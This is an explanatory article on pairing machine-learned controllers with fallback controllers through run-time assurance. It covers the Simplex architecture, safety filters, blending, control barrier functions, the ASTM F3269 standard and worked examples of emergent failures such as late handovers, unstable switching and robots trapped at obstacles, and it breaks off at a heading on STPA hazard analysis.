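# Emergent failures when a machine-learning controller is paired with a fallback controller

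## How a learned controller and its fallback fit together

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements, such as speed and distance, into commands, such as brake pressure or thrust. Engineers now often obtain controllers by machine learning, training a neural network on examples or by trial and error instead of writing the control law themselves. A learned controller can perform very well, but usually nobody can show in advance that it will behave acceptably in every situation. Engineers therefore often leave the learned controller in charge but add a simpler fallback controller. A monitor continually checks whether the learned controller should remain in charge, and a switch selects which controller's command reaches the machine. The general practice of keeping a system safe by watching it in operation and intervening when necessary is called run-time assurance.

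The fallback controller and the switch that activates it prevent accidents, but they also interact with the learned controller, and the combination can fail in ways that neither controller does alone. The switch may hand over too late for the fallback to prevent an accident, even though the fallback works as designed, or the fallback may interrupt the learned controller when it was about to act correctly.

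### Why engineers add a fallback

Safety-critical machines must meet safety targets far too strict to verify by testing. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note in their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that in commercial aviation, "extremely improbable" means a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. For conventional software, engineers also rely on understanding in detail how the program works. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for most machine-learning components, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of trained weights. They prefer to place little trust in the network and guard it with conventionally engineered parts.

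Some reasons to distrust a learned controller lie outside its neural network. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) points out that the network depends on a large body of surrounding code that attackers can reach. It also notes that makers of graphics processors optimise the average response time and let the worst case vary widely. A fallback controller therefore has to cover for late and corrupted commands as well as wrong ones.

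Engineers also have an economic reason to use this design. The monitor and the fallback only have to enforce a safety limit, so according to Hobbs and colleagues, verifying them does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. This is a large part of the appeal for machine learning, where retraining is routine. But the guarantee covers only the safety limit, so an aircraft that never hits the ground satisfies it even if it never completes its mission.

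Run-time assurance has already saved at least one life. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A run-time assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller was a human pilot, but the architecture is the same when that controller is a machine-learning system.

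### One control cycle

The computer repeats the same cycle many times a second. Sensors deliver the current state $x$, for a car its distance from an obstacle and its speed. The learned controller proposes a command $u_L$. The monitor uses a model of the machine's motion, $F$, to predict the state one step ahead if that command goes through, and checks whether the predicted state lies in the recoverable set $R$, the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. The switch then selects a command, the machine acts on it, and the sensors measure the new state. As a formula, with $u_F(x)$ for the fallback's command and $u_{act}$ for the command that reaches the machine:

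$$u_{act} = \begin{cases} u_L & \text{if } F(x, u_L) \in R \\ u_F(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the rule to work, the designer has to establish that the fallback controller, started anywhere in $R$, keeps the machine inside $R$. Then, if the machine starts in $R$, both branches of the rule lead to another state in $R$, and the same reasoning applies in the next cycle. This argument holds however the learned controller arrives at its proposals, but it assumes that the model predicts correctly, the sensors measure correctly, and the fallback command takes effect at once.

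The recoverable set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but which no controller can stop in time. For a car at distance $d$ and speed $v$ whose fallback can brake at $a$, the recoverable set consists of all states with $d \ge v^2/(2a)$. Weaker brakes give a smaller set, so whether a state is recoverable depends on the fallback.

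A designer can define the set explicitly, by an inequality like the one just given, worked out before the machine runs. The check then takes very little computing, but for a machine with many state variables the inequality is hard to find and usually excludes many recoverable states. The set can also be defined implicitly. In every cycle the monitor simulates what would happen if the fallback took over now, and accepts the state if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aeroplane. This needs more computing during operation, and the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it has to go. But the fallback itself does not have to be reliable, because if its newest plan fails the check, the machine can follow the last plan that passed.

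Too large a set lets the machine drift into states from which it cannot be rescued, while too small a set takes control from the learned controller unnecessarily. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to combine the advantages of both definitions by certifying many partial sets beforehand and letting the monitor assemble the ones that fit the situation. On their path-following robot, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, under a tenth of the control period. The designer has to budget for the worst case, which is almost 150 times the average.

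### The Simplex architecture

The combination of an unverified controller, a fallback controller and a switch is called the Simplex architecture, and it predates the present use of neural networks. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, developed it at Carnegie Mellon University because operators of factories and weapon systems did not dare to update their software. In one of their anecdotes, a plant never adopted a proven improvement to its process because the last attempt to modify the control code had halted production, and the line manager did not want that to happen again.

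The usual protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority result. Sha and colleagues saw that this creates an "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the improvement has no effect, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings down the system. Sha and colleagues therefore stopped requiring identical outputs. The old and new controllers may issue different commands as long as both satisfy the same requirements on the state of the plant. They divided those states into operational states, mishaps, and hazardous states in between, which serve as a safety margin.

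By 1998 Seto, Krogh and colleagues had demonstrated the scheme on a coating process used in semiconductor manufacture, in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. Sha restated the principle in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. Engineers later applied it to security, deep learning and reinforcement learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer underneath machines that use large general-purpose models to perceive and plan.

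In 1995, the designers expected to relax the run-time checks on a new module as they gained experience with it. They may never be able to relax them for a learned controller, since nobody expects to verify it later. The switch, originally meant to protect the system in the weeks after an upgrade, and its side effects become a permanent part of how the machine behaves.

### Filters, blends and latches

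Simplex is all or nothing: one controller or the other has the machine. A safety filter alters the command as little as possible instead. In each cycle it solves a small optimisation problem,

$$u_{act} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_L\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i(x)\,u + b_i(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i,$$

where $U$ contains the commands that the actuators can carry out, and each inequality excludes commands that would push the state over the edge of the safe region. When a learned controller calls for full throttle a little too close to the car ahead, a Simplex switch brakes, whereas a filter merely reduces the throttle to the highest permissible value. The filter needs a more detailed model and more computation, and it can trap a system at a resting point short of its goal.

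Sources disagree about whether Simplex or a filter runs more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering, the rapid switching back and forth between controllers, with Simplex, and credit filters with smooth output. Jäger and colleagues count chattering among the weaknesses of filters, because near the boundary small fluctuations turn the constraints on and off. Both can be right, since the filter's formula gives smooth output but real machines introduce fluctuations. Jäger and colleagues were also building a Simplex system and arguing for that choice. A less common variant blends the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues object that the two commands can cancel each other. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, an even blend drives straight into it.

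The designer also has to decide when the learned controller regains control. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the state is acceptable again. If the learned controller then repeats the command that caused the takeover, the fallback takes over again, which leads to chattering. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground, and other systems wait for a human to reset them. Latching avoids chattering but makes interruptions longer. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues verified versions with and without a return to the main controller. The version with a return requires an extra proof that whenever the release condition allows the return, the condition for trusting the main controller already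 holds.

### A car and a wall

A car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s, and its fallback controller can brake at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres. A designer who considers only the fallback will set the monitor to intervene when the wall is 40 metres away.

But the monitor runs only every 0.1 seconds. The car may cross the 40-metre line just after one check, and by the next it has covered another 2 metres. Suppose further that the takeover takes 0.5 seconds, because the switch has to confirm the alarm and the brakes have to build up pressure. That adds 10 metres. With $\tau$ for the interval between checks and $\delta$ for the takeover delay, the distance at which the monitor has to intervene is

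$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v(\tau + \delta) = 40 + 2 + 10 = 52 \text{ metres}.$$

The switching rule given earlier accounts for the 2 metres because it looks one step ahead. It accounts for the 10 metres only if the designer has built the delay into the model. Slagel and colleagues had a similar problem when they verified a drone that follows another drone and brakes when it comes too close. They could complete the proof only after adding an upper limit on the time between checks, a requirement they discovered while trying to prove safety.

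Even 52 metres is enough only if the car holds its speed until the brakes engage. If the learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during those 0.6 seconds, the car covers 12.5 metres, reaches 21.8 m/s and needs another 47.5 metres to stop, for a total of 60 metres. With the monitor set to 52 metres, it would hit the wall at about 9 m/s. The right threshold therefore depends on what the learned controller might do just before it loses command, which nobody could verify.

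### Systems of systems and emergent failures

Writers sometimes call such a machine a "system of systems". The strict sense of the term goes back to *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) and requires two kinds of independence. The components must be able to operate usefully on their own, and their owners must actually run and manage them for purposes of their own. An air defence network with no single commanding or purchasing authority qualifies, but a single missile does not, however complicated its parts. In the loose sense, the term covers any assembly of parts that are themselves systems. Maier remarks that a personal computer then qualifies too, so the term no longer distinguishes anything.

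A car or drone with a learned controller and a fallback is a system of systems only in the loose sense, because one manufacturer decides on both controllers and can change either to suit the other. The strict sense requires independently managed systems, such as drones run by different operators in the same airspace, each with its own run-time assurance. The manufacturer can correct a bad interaction within one machine, but perhaps nobody has the authority to correct one between independently managed machines.

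An emergent failure is one in which the whole system fails although each part meets its own specification. Bloomfield and Rushby call much the same thing "system failures" and attribute them to unanticipated interactions among components that work correctly. Suppose the car's learned controller brakes late but hard, at 8 m/s², so that it needs only 25 metres to stop. The monitor intervenes at 40 metres, as specified, when the learned controller has correctly not yet begun to brake. By the time the fallback has command, the wall may be only 28 metres away, and the car hits it at about 11 m/s. Either controller would have stopped the car if it had been driving alone from the start.

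One way to test whether a failure was emergent is to repeat the same situation with one part removed. If the failure disappears, and no part broke its specification in the original run, the failure was emergent. The remaining parts must still be able to do the task, since a car with no controller would also avoid hitting a wall. A harder problem is that a learned controller often has no safety specification to break. Engineers then need a substitute, and the natural one is how the controller behaves by itself in the same situation. If it would have hit the wall on its own, the crash counts as a failed rescue, which lowers the system's coverage, the share of the learned controller's accidents that the monitor and fallback prevent.

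An emergent failure does not have to be a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a self-driving car whose main controller correctly finds that a manoeuvre is safe and optimal, but the manoeuvre would trigger a more sensitive emergency braking system. The controller must then choose a worse manoeuvre, or the car will brake unnecessarily.

The crash would be emergent under the definition above even if an engineer had predicted it to the metre, because the definition doesn't depend on what anyone knew. It depends on the error lying in how the parts combine. The monitor and the switch each pass their tests, and the missing 12 metres appear only when someone compares the threshold in one document with the delay in another, so more testing of the single parts would never find them. A sceptic may object that "emergent" only means "not yet analysed", and that this is an ordinary design error anyone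 could have found by multiplying 20 m/s by 0.6 seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby's wording invites the objection, because whether an interaction is unanticipated depends on who was doing the anticipating. The sceptic is right that the crash can be analysed and that the label doesn't explain it. But the objection is strongest for a car and a wall, where a short list covers every interaction. It is much less clear that the analysis could ever be complete for a learned controller whose behaviour nobody can write down and which changes with every retraining.

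### What ASTM F3269 standardises

Engineers who build such systems for aircraft can follow ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). ASTM first issued it in 2017 with unmanned aircraft in mind. It prescribes an architecture and requirements for each part, but leaves the algorithms to the designer. In the standard's terms, the learned controller is the "complex function" and the fallback is the "recovery function", and a person may fill either role. An input manager checks sensor data before they reach the monitor or the fallback.

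Several of the mandatory requirements concern the connections between parts. Designers must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, which would have revealed the missing 12 metres. They must also ensure that switching controllers causes no harmful jolt, but preventing chattering is only recommended. Finally, they must determine the operating conditions in which both the monitor and the fallback demonstrably work, and use the system only in those conditions. ASTM calls this range of conditions "coverage", which is different from the share of accidents prevented.

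The standard excludes the integration of hardware and software, and it applies to several assurance systems on one aircraft only if they do not compete for the same output. Hobbs and colleagues give an example of such competition, in which an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, and a separate assurance system guards against each danger. One existing design deals with the more critical danger first, as a human pilot would, and may take the aircraft out of its permitted airspace to avoid the ground.

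## What mathematics proves about the combined controller

Control theory shows that two controllers that work on their own can fail when a switch alternates between them, a blend mixes their commands or a safety filter corrects one of them. Each of these failures can occur even in a machine with two state variables and no delays, noise or broken parts. A designer can meet every requirement of F3269 without knowing whether the combined controller will work.

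A controller is stable if it brings the machine back to its target after a disturbance. Near the target, a machine under a fixed controller approximately follows $\dot{x} = Ax$, where $x$ is the deviation from the target, $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change, and the matrix $A$ describes the machine and controller together. The controller is stable exactly when all eigenvalues of $A$, the growth rates of the machine's basic motions, have negative real parts. Engineers can also prove stability by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the machine moves, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction.

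### Switching between two stable controllers

Control engineers usually credit the standard example to Branicky (1998), in *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems*. It uses the matrices

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ -100 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 100 \\ -10 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the matrix $A_1$ describe the machine under the learned controller and $A_2$ the same machine under the fallback. Both matrices have eigenvalues $-1 \pm 31.6i$. Under either controller alone, the state spirals clockwise into the target. Each revolution takes 0.2 seconds and brings the state 18% closer.

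The spirals are long and thin, however. Under the learned controller, a state at distance 1 on the horizontal axis swings out to a distance of 3.01 on the vertical axis before it swings back in. Under the fallback, the long axis is horizontal. If the switch uses the learned controller in quadrants 2 and 4 and the fallback in quadrants 1 and 3, each controller acts only while the state swings outward, and the switch replaces it just before it would bring the state back in. The distance then grows by a factor of 3.01 in every quadrant, or $3.01^4 \approx 82$ per revolution. A deviation of one millimetre becomes 6.7 metres in 0.4 seconds.

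With the quadrants exchanged, each controller performs only its inward swing, and the distance falls to less than 1% of its previous value with each revolution. The controllers and the number of switches are unchanged. In lecture notes on switched systems, Peet lists such behaviour as non-intuitive, along with the ability of well-chosen switching to stabilise two systems that are each unstable.

A designer could apply the bad rule by accident. A monitor that uses the learned controller in some regions of the state space and the fallback in others follows a rule of exactly this form, and its designer chose those regions to prevent collisions, not spirals. The example doesn't show how often real regions cause spirals, but it proves that no amount of testing the two controllers separately can rule them out.

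### Three cures and their price

A designer can look for a common Lyapunov function, a single quantity that falls under both controllers and so keeps falling however the system switches between them. *Affine characterizations of minimum and mode-dependent dwell-times for uncertain linear switched systems* (2012) explains that any system stable under every switching sequence must have such a function, though not necessarily a simple quadratic one. Branicky's pair has none, because some switching sequence makes it unstable. This approach is difficult with a learned controller because the designer must prove that the quantity always falls under a neural network's commands. Engineers added the fallback because they could not prove that kind of property.

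*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives each controller its own Lyapunov function instead. The combination stays near the target if, whenever a controller regains command, its function has a lower value than when that controller last gave up command. In the example, $V_1 = 10x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is a Lyapunov function for the learned controller. Its value is 9 when the learned controller first hands over and 819 when that controller regains command a twentieth of a second later, so the bad rule fails the test.

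A Simplex switch can hardly use this test. To check a switch back to the learned controller, the test requires a Lyapunov function for that controller, and usually none is known. The fallback's Lyapunov function is known, but a monitor that detects danger must switch to the fallback regardless of that function's value.

The third cure is a minimum dwell time, a waiting period between switches long enough to make every sequence that respects it stable. For Branicky's pair we can calculate it. $V_1$ decays as $e^{-2t}$ under the learned controller, and $V_2 = x_1^2 + 10x_2^2$ decays equally fast under the fallback. At a switch, the value of the new function can be up to ten times that of the old one. The decay outweighs the jump if

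$$10\,e^{-2T} < 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad T > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 10 \approx 1.15 \text{ seconds}.$$

Each controller therefore has to stay in control for almost six revolutions. This estimate can't be lowered much, because if each controller stays in control for only 1.14 seconds, a badly timed sequence of switches still makes the state grow.

A waiting period does harm only when a takeover is urgent. If the car from the earlier example had a dwell time of 1.15 seconds and the learned controller had just regained command, it would cover another 23 metres at 20 m/s before the fallback could brake. The monitor would therefore have to intervene at 75 metres instead of 52.

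The designer can avoid this by letting the fallback interrupt at any moment and making only the fallback wait before it gives command back. The fallback must then stay in command for 2.3 seconds so that both jumps, up to a hundredfold together, can decay. This wait reduces performance instead of safety, which is a mathematical argument for latched designs. A less strict alternative is to require only an average dwell time. According to *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009), consecutive switches may then follow each other quickly as long as the average interval exceeds a constant, so a system can tolerate an occasional emergency but not a run of them.

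All these numbers require a stable learned controller and a known $V_1$. The 2009 criterion also covers combinations that include unstable controllers, provided the stable ones compensate for them, but the designer still needs a bound on how fast the state can grow under the unstable ones.

Adding more fallback controllers adds more switching. Jäger and colleagues' robot chooses among several fallbacks, and Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, switch between fallbacks that run at different rates to save computing time. They warn that changing only the rate of a stable control loop can cause unstable transients, so they allow only changes that pass a test with multiple Lyapunov functions. They also turn a recovery deadline into a minimum decay rate for the fallback. Faster decay also allows shorter dwell times, because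 the Lyapunov function makes up for a jump sooner.

### Why switches chatter

Chattering occurs when each controller drives the machine towards the region where the other takes over. Suppose a drone's learned controller flies it towards the switching boundary and its fallback flies it back. If the switch reacted instantly, it would switch infinitely often in a finite time. In a real machine, the interval between checks limits how often it can switch.

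Engineers usually add hysteresis, a band of width $w$ between the point where the fallback takes over and the point where it returns control. One cycle then lasts $w/p + w/q$. With both speeds at 1 m/s and a band of 10 centimetres, the drone switches ten times a second. To guarantee 1.15 seconds between switches, the band must be 1.15 metres wide, and the learned controller loses that much space.

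During rapid chattering, the learned controller is in command for a share $q/(p+q)$ of the time, and the drone follows the average of the two controllers, weighted by their time in command. Nobody designed or tested this average, and it may be unstable.

### Blending two stable controllers

Blending architectures mix the commands deliberately. If the machine responds linearly to its command, a blend of two linear controllers averages their matrices. Take

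$$B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 10 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(B_1 + B_2) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 5 \\ 5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ each have the double eigenvalue $-1$, so both controllers are stable. Their average has the eigenvalues $-6$ and $+4$, and a deviation in the unstable direction grows 55-fold per second. Under $B_1$, the second variable drives the first but nothing drives the second, so the disturbance dies out. Under $B_2$, the first drives the second but nothing drives the first. In the blend, each variable amplifies the other. Uneven blends can also be unstable. With a weight $\lambda$ on the first controller, the larger eigenvalue is $-1 + 10\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)}$, which is positive for every $\lambda$ between about 1% and 99%.

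*Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem extends beyond one pair, for machines with at least two state variables and as many independent commands. For any linear fallback, except one that reaches the target in a single step, and any fixed weight strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second linear controller that is stable by itself but makes the blend unstable. The designer therefore cannot choose such a fallback and a fixed weight that are safe with every stable partner.

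The partner controller in the proof is chosen to cause harm, unlike one produced by training, so failures might be rare when the two controllers are similar. Earlier work on blending assumed that their commands never differ by more than a fixed amount. Li and colleagues object that the commands may differ completely when the state is far from the target, and that there is little point in blending two similar controllers. The second objection seems stronger to me, because a fallback that always roughly agrees with the learned controller would also share most of its mistakes.

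Li and colleagues' own repair replaces the fixed weight with one that can only fall. The learned controller starts with full weight and loses at least a fixed amount at every step until the machine reaches its target or the fallback has full control. They prove that the machine then converges exponentially, provided the part of its behaviour that the linear model omits is small enough. In a simulation of charging electric vehicles, they trained a controller on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic and tested it on days after working from home had changed demand. The adaptive blend's average reward was 1951.2, against 1540.3 for the learned controller alone. The scheme suits tasks that end at a target, because in a car that drives all day the learned controller would lose its weight early and never regain it.

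### How a barrier function works

A safety filter avoids both switching and fixed weights. Most filters rest on a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive at safe states, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. For a machine that follows $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ is its motion without any command and $g$ the effect of the command $u$, the filter demands

$$\nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

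The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases from there. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = ch$, with slope $c$. With this choice, the machine may approach the edge, but $h$ can fall no faster than $e^{-ct}$ and never reaches zero. $h$ qualifies as a barrier function only if every safe state has at least one permitted command.

This condition is one of the inequalities in the filter's optimisation problem described earlier. The problem is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under linear inequalities. With a single barrier, the solution is a short formula. If the command violates the inequality, the formula adds the smallest push away from the edge needed to satisfy it.

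### A robot stuck behind a disc

The push can cancel the command completely. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give the exact condition for such an undesired equilibrium. Write $\tilde{f}(x) = f(x) + g(x)u_L(x)$ for the motion that the unfiltered controller would produce, and $G$ for the matrix with which the filter weights changes to the command. A state $x_*$ other than the goal is a resting point of the filtered machine if and only if

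$$h(x_*) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{f}(x_*) = \delta\, g(x_*)\,G(x_*)^{-1} g(x_*)^\top \nabla h(x_*) \ \text{ for some } \delta < 0.$$

In the simplest case, this means that the machine is at the edge of the obstacle and the controller is steering straight into it.

In one example, a point robot moves at whatever velocity it is commanded. Its goal is the origin, and at position $(x_1, x_2)$ its controller commands $(-x_1, -5x_2)$. The obstacle is a disc of radius 1 centred at $(3, 0)$, so the barrier function is $h = (x_1 - 3)^2 + x_2^2 - 1$. At $(4, 0)$, on the far side of the disc from the goal, the controller commands $(-4, 0)$, directly into the disc. The filter forbids leftward movement there, so the closest permitted command is to stand still.

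After a small disturbance, the robot slides back to $(4, 0)$. At an angle $\theta$ around the disc, measured from $(4, 0)$, the command moves it along the edge at a velocity of $\sin\theta\,(3 - 4\cos\theta)$, which is negative for small positive angles. The velocity changes sign at $\cos\theta = 0.75$, which gives two more resting points at $(3.75, \pm 0.66)$. These are saddle points, from which almost any disturbance moves the robot away. Every start with $x_1 = 5$ that is within 2.7 units of the horizontal axis leads the robot to $(4, 0)$, where it stays.

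The controller reaches the goal from every start when there is no disc, and the filter never lets the robot touch the disc. Both meet their specifications, but the robot never reaches the goal. This result also depends on the factor 5 in the command. If the factor were below 4, the robot would slide around the disc from almost every start. Retraining that moved the factor from 3.9 to 4.1 would trap the robot, and no test of the controller alone would reveal the problem, because both versions work perfectly in open space.

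Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, had already proved that such traps exist. They studied a related program that pursues the goal through a Lyapunov function, imposed as a soft constraint, instead of correcting another controller's command. Their robot got stuck at the top of a disc-shaped obstacle, even when it started well away from it. They also found that, for this kind of robot, a resting point is a trap if the Lyapunov function's level curve bends more sharply there than the edge of the obstacle. A flat wall does not bend, so it traps the robot more easily than a small disc does.

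At least one undesired equilibrium, a point other than the goal where the robot can come to rest, is usually unavoidable. If the obstacle is bounded, no smooth controller can be safe and also reach the goal from every start. For a single obstacle in the plane, Mestres and colleagues show that, apart from degenerate cases, the number of undesired equilibria is odd and saddle points outnumber traps by one. A designer can therefore do no better than one saddle point, which stops the robot only from starts along a single curve.

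### Running away and going round in circles

The state of a filtered machine can also grow without bound. Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear machine with fewer commands than state variables has a safety limit that allows this. One example, with two state variables and one command, is $\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $\dot{x}_2 = u$, with the safety limit $x_2 \ge -1$. A positive $x_1$ shrinks only while $x_2 < -x_1$. Once $x_1$ exceeds 1, the limit rules this out, and $x_1$ grows exponentially under any controller that respects the limit. The filter still keeps $x_2$ within its limit, so the fault lies in the safety specification, which omits $x_1$.

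In three dimensions, the machine can circle an obstacle endlessly. Mestres and colleagues construct a case with a sphere of radius 1 centred at $(2, 0, 0)$, where the state follows a circle on the sphere's surface and takes about 6.3 seconds per lap. This cycle exists for every slope $c$, and a monitor that looks for stationary machines would miss it. In the plane, a sufficiently large slope rules out such cycles. If the edge of the safe set is bounded, a large enough slope also prevents runaway from any chosen bounded region of starting states.

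### Repairs

Tuning the slope of $\alpha$ does not remove an undesired equilibrium, because $h$ is zero there and so $\alpha(h)$ is zero whatever the slope. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) describes a proposal in which a neural network adjusts $\alpha$ during operation to reduce the time spent stuck. This may change which starting states lead to the equilibrium, but it does not change where the equilibrium is.

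Changing the controller can remove the trap, as the factor in the disc example shows, but not always. Mestres and colleagues construct a curved obstacle that traps the machine under every stabilising linear controller. They leave open whether a nonlinear controller could avoid the trap, so a neural network might do better there. They also show that a safe set never creates a trap if it is bounded by a level curve of the controller's own Lyapunov function, but the filter never intervenes inside such a set.

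Most other repairs change the Lyapunov function. In 2020, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada rotated it as the robot neared the obstacle, so that the controller no longer steered straight at the edge. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, object that this repair merely assumes that the enlarged program always has a solution. Their modification needs no extra assumptions and removes all undesired equilibria in the interior of the safe set, but only one type on its edge. Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, reshape the Lyapunov function to make it compatible with the obstacles, meaning that the goal is the only stable equilibrium. Their conditions cover quadratic functions and two classes of machine, one linear.

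These repairs require a Lyapunov function that the designer can rotate or reshape, and a neural network that outputs commands doesn't come with one. The designer could retrain the network or let a planner choose an intermediate goal to the side of the obstacle, but the proofs cover neither option.

### When barriers conflict

Several barriers together may leave no permitted command. Suppose a car drives between two others and must keep at least 5 metres from each. The car ahead travels at 10 m/s, the car behind at 20 m/s, and both gaps are 10 metres. With a slope of 0.5 per second, the front barrier allows a speed of at most $10 + 0.5 \times 5 = 12.5$ m/s, while the rear barrier requires at least $20 - 0.5 \times 5 = 17.5$ m/s. The car can easily satisfy either barrier alone, but not both. A slope of 2 per second makes the program solvable at first, but the other two cars are still getting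 closer to each other, and after at most half a second it again has no solution.

Reis and Aguiar prove that the program always has a solution if there is only one barrier or if the machine stands still without a command, as the point robot does. The middle car meets neither condition, since the gaps change even if it does nothing. In 2025, Reis and colleagues derived a sufficient condition for the remaining cases that the designer can check state by state. None of these results accounts for limits on the size of the command. As Jäger and colleagues point out, limits on the actuators can also leave the program without a solution, and the safety guarantee lapses when the solver fails or finishes late. The theory doesn't specify what the machine should do then, so the programmer has to decide, perhaps by repeating the last command or by ranking the barriers, as in the aircraft that leaves its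 permitted airspace to avoid the ground.

Using several barriers also creates new traps where their edges meet. In the disc example, the controller got trapped only if it steered exactly perpendicular to the edge. In a corner, the filter can push away from both walls, so it can cancel any command that points between the two perpendiculars. Corners should therefore trap a much wider range of controllers than smooth obstacles do.

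### Assumptions that a learned controller breaks

The guarantees assume that the designer knows $f$ and $g$ exactly. Suppose $h$ measures the distance to an obstacle and the model's estimate of its rate of change is off by up to $e$. The filter then guarantees only that $h$ stays above $-e/c$. With an unmodelled wind of 0.5 m/s and a slope $c$ of 2 per second, a drone can end up 25 centimetres inside the forbidden zone. A slope of 10 per second reduces this to 5 centimetres.

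They also assume that the filter knows the exact state at every instant. When it doesn't, a steep slope does harm. An error of $n$ in the measured distance changes the permitted speed by $cn$. At a slope of 10, an error of 5 centimetres shifts it by 0.5 m/s, and the direction of the shift changes with each measurement, so the filter chatters. Infrequent checks have a similar effect. If the machine holds each command for a time $T$ while the barrier is active, $h$ becomes about $(1 - cT)h$ by the next check, which is negative once $cT$ exceeds 1. With ten checks a second, any slope above 10 can carry the machine across the edge before the filter pushes it back. The large slopes that prevent cycles and runaway may therefore be unusable on a real machine, especially if a neural network also estimates the state from camera images.

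Finally, Mestres and colleagues assume that the controller would reach the goal from any starting point without the filter, and that its command depends smoothly on the current state. The first property is usually unproven for a learned controller, and a network with memory lacks the second. Without these properties, the counts of traps and saddle points no longer hold, and the network may have its own resting points in open space.

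An engineer can still check the condition for an undesired equilibrium when the controller is a network without memory. The check evaluates the condition point by point along the edge of the safe set and looks for places where the command steers straight into the unsafe region. For the disc, this is a search over a single angle. The search grows quickly with the number of state variables, and the engineer has to repeat it after every retraining.

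## What hazard analysis finds before anything is built

The mathematical checks need equations for the machine and often the trained network. Engineers can begin a hazard analysis much earlier, with a diagram of what each part sends to the others. They use the diagram to work out how the planned system could cause an accident and what the design must require of each part.

### Why a list of component failures falls short

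Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the established method, works upwards from the components. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied it to a system that warns a car's driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. In FMEA, analysts divide the system into components and list how each could fail, why, and with what effect on the whole. They score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiply the scores into a risk priority number of up to 125. With this method, they consider only one cause of an effect at a time.

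Such a list has no obvious place for the car that hit the wall while its fallback worked as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook* that studying the parts separately is enough to understand the whole only if the parts behave the same alone as together and no feedback loops connect them. A learned controller and its fallback break both conditions because each starts from the state in which the other left the machine.

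One example is a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Reversing an engine's thrust in the air is dangerous, so an interlock blocks the thrust reversers until switches detect the aircraft's weight on its wheels. The aircraft touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches did not trip. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The interlock worked as its designers intended and kept the reversers blocked, so the engines pushed the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

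### STPA step by step

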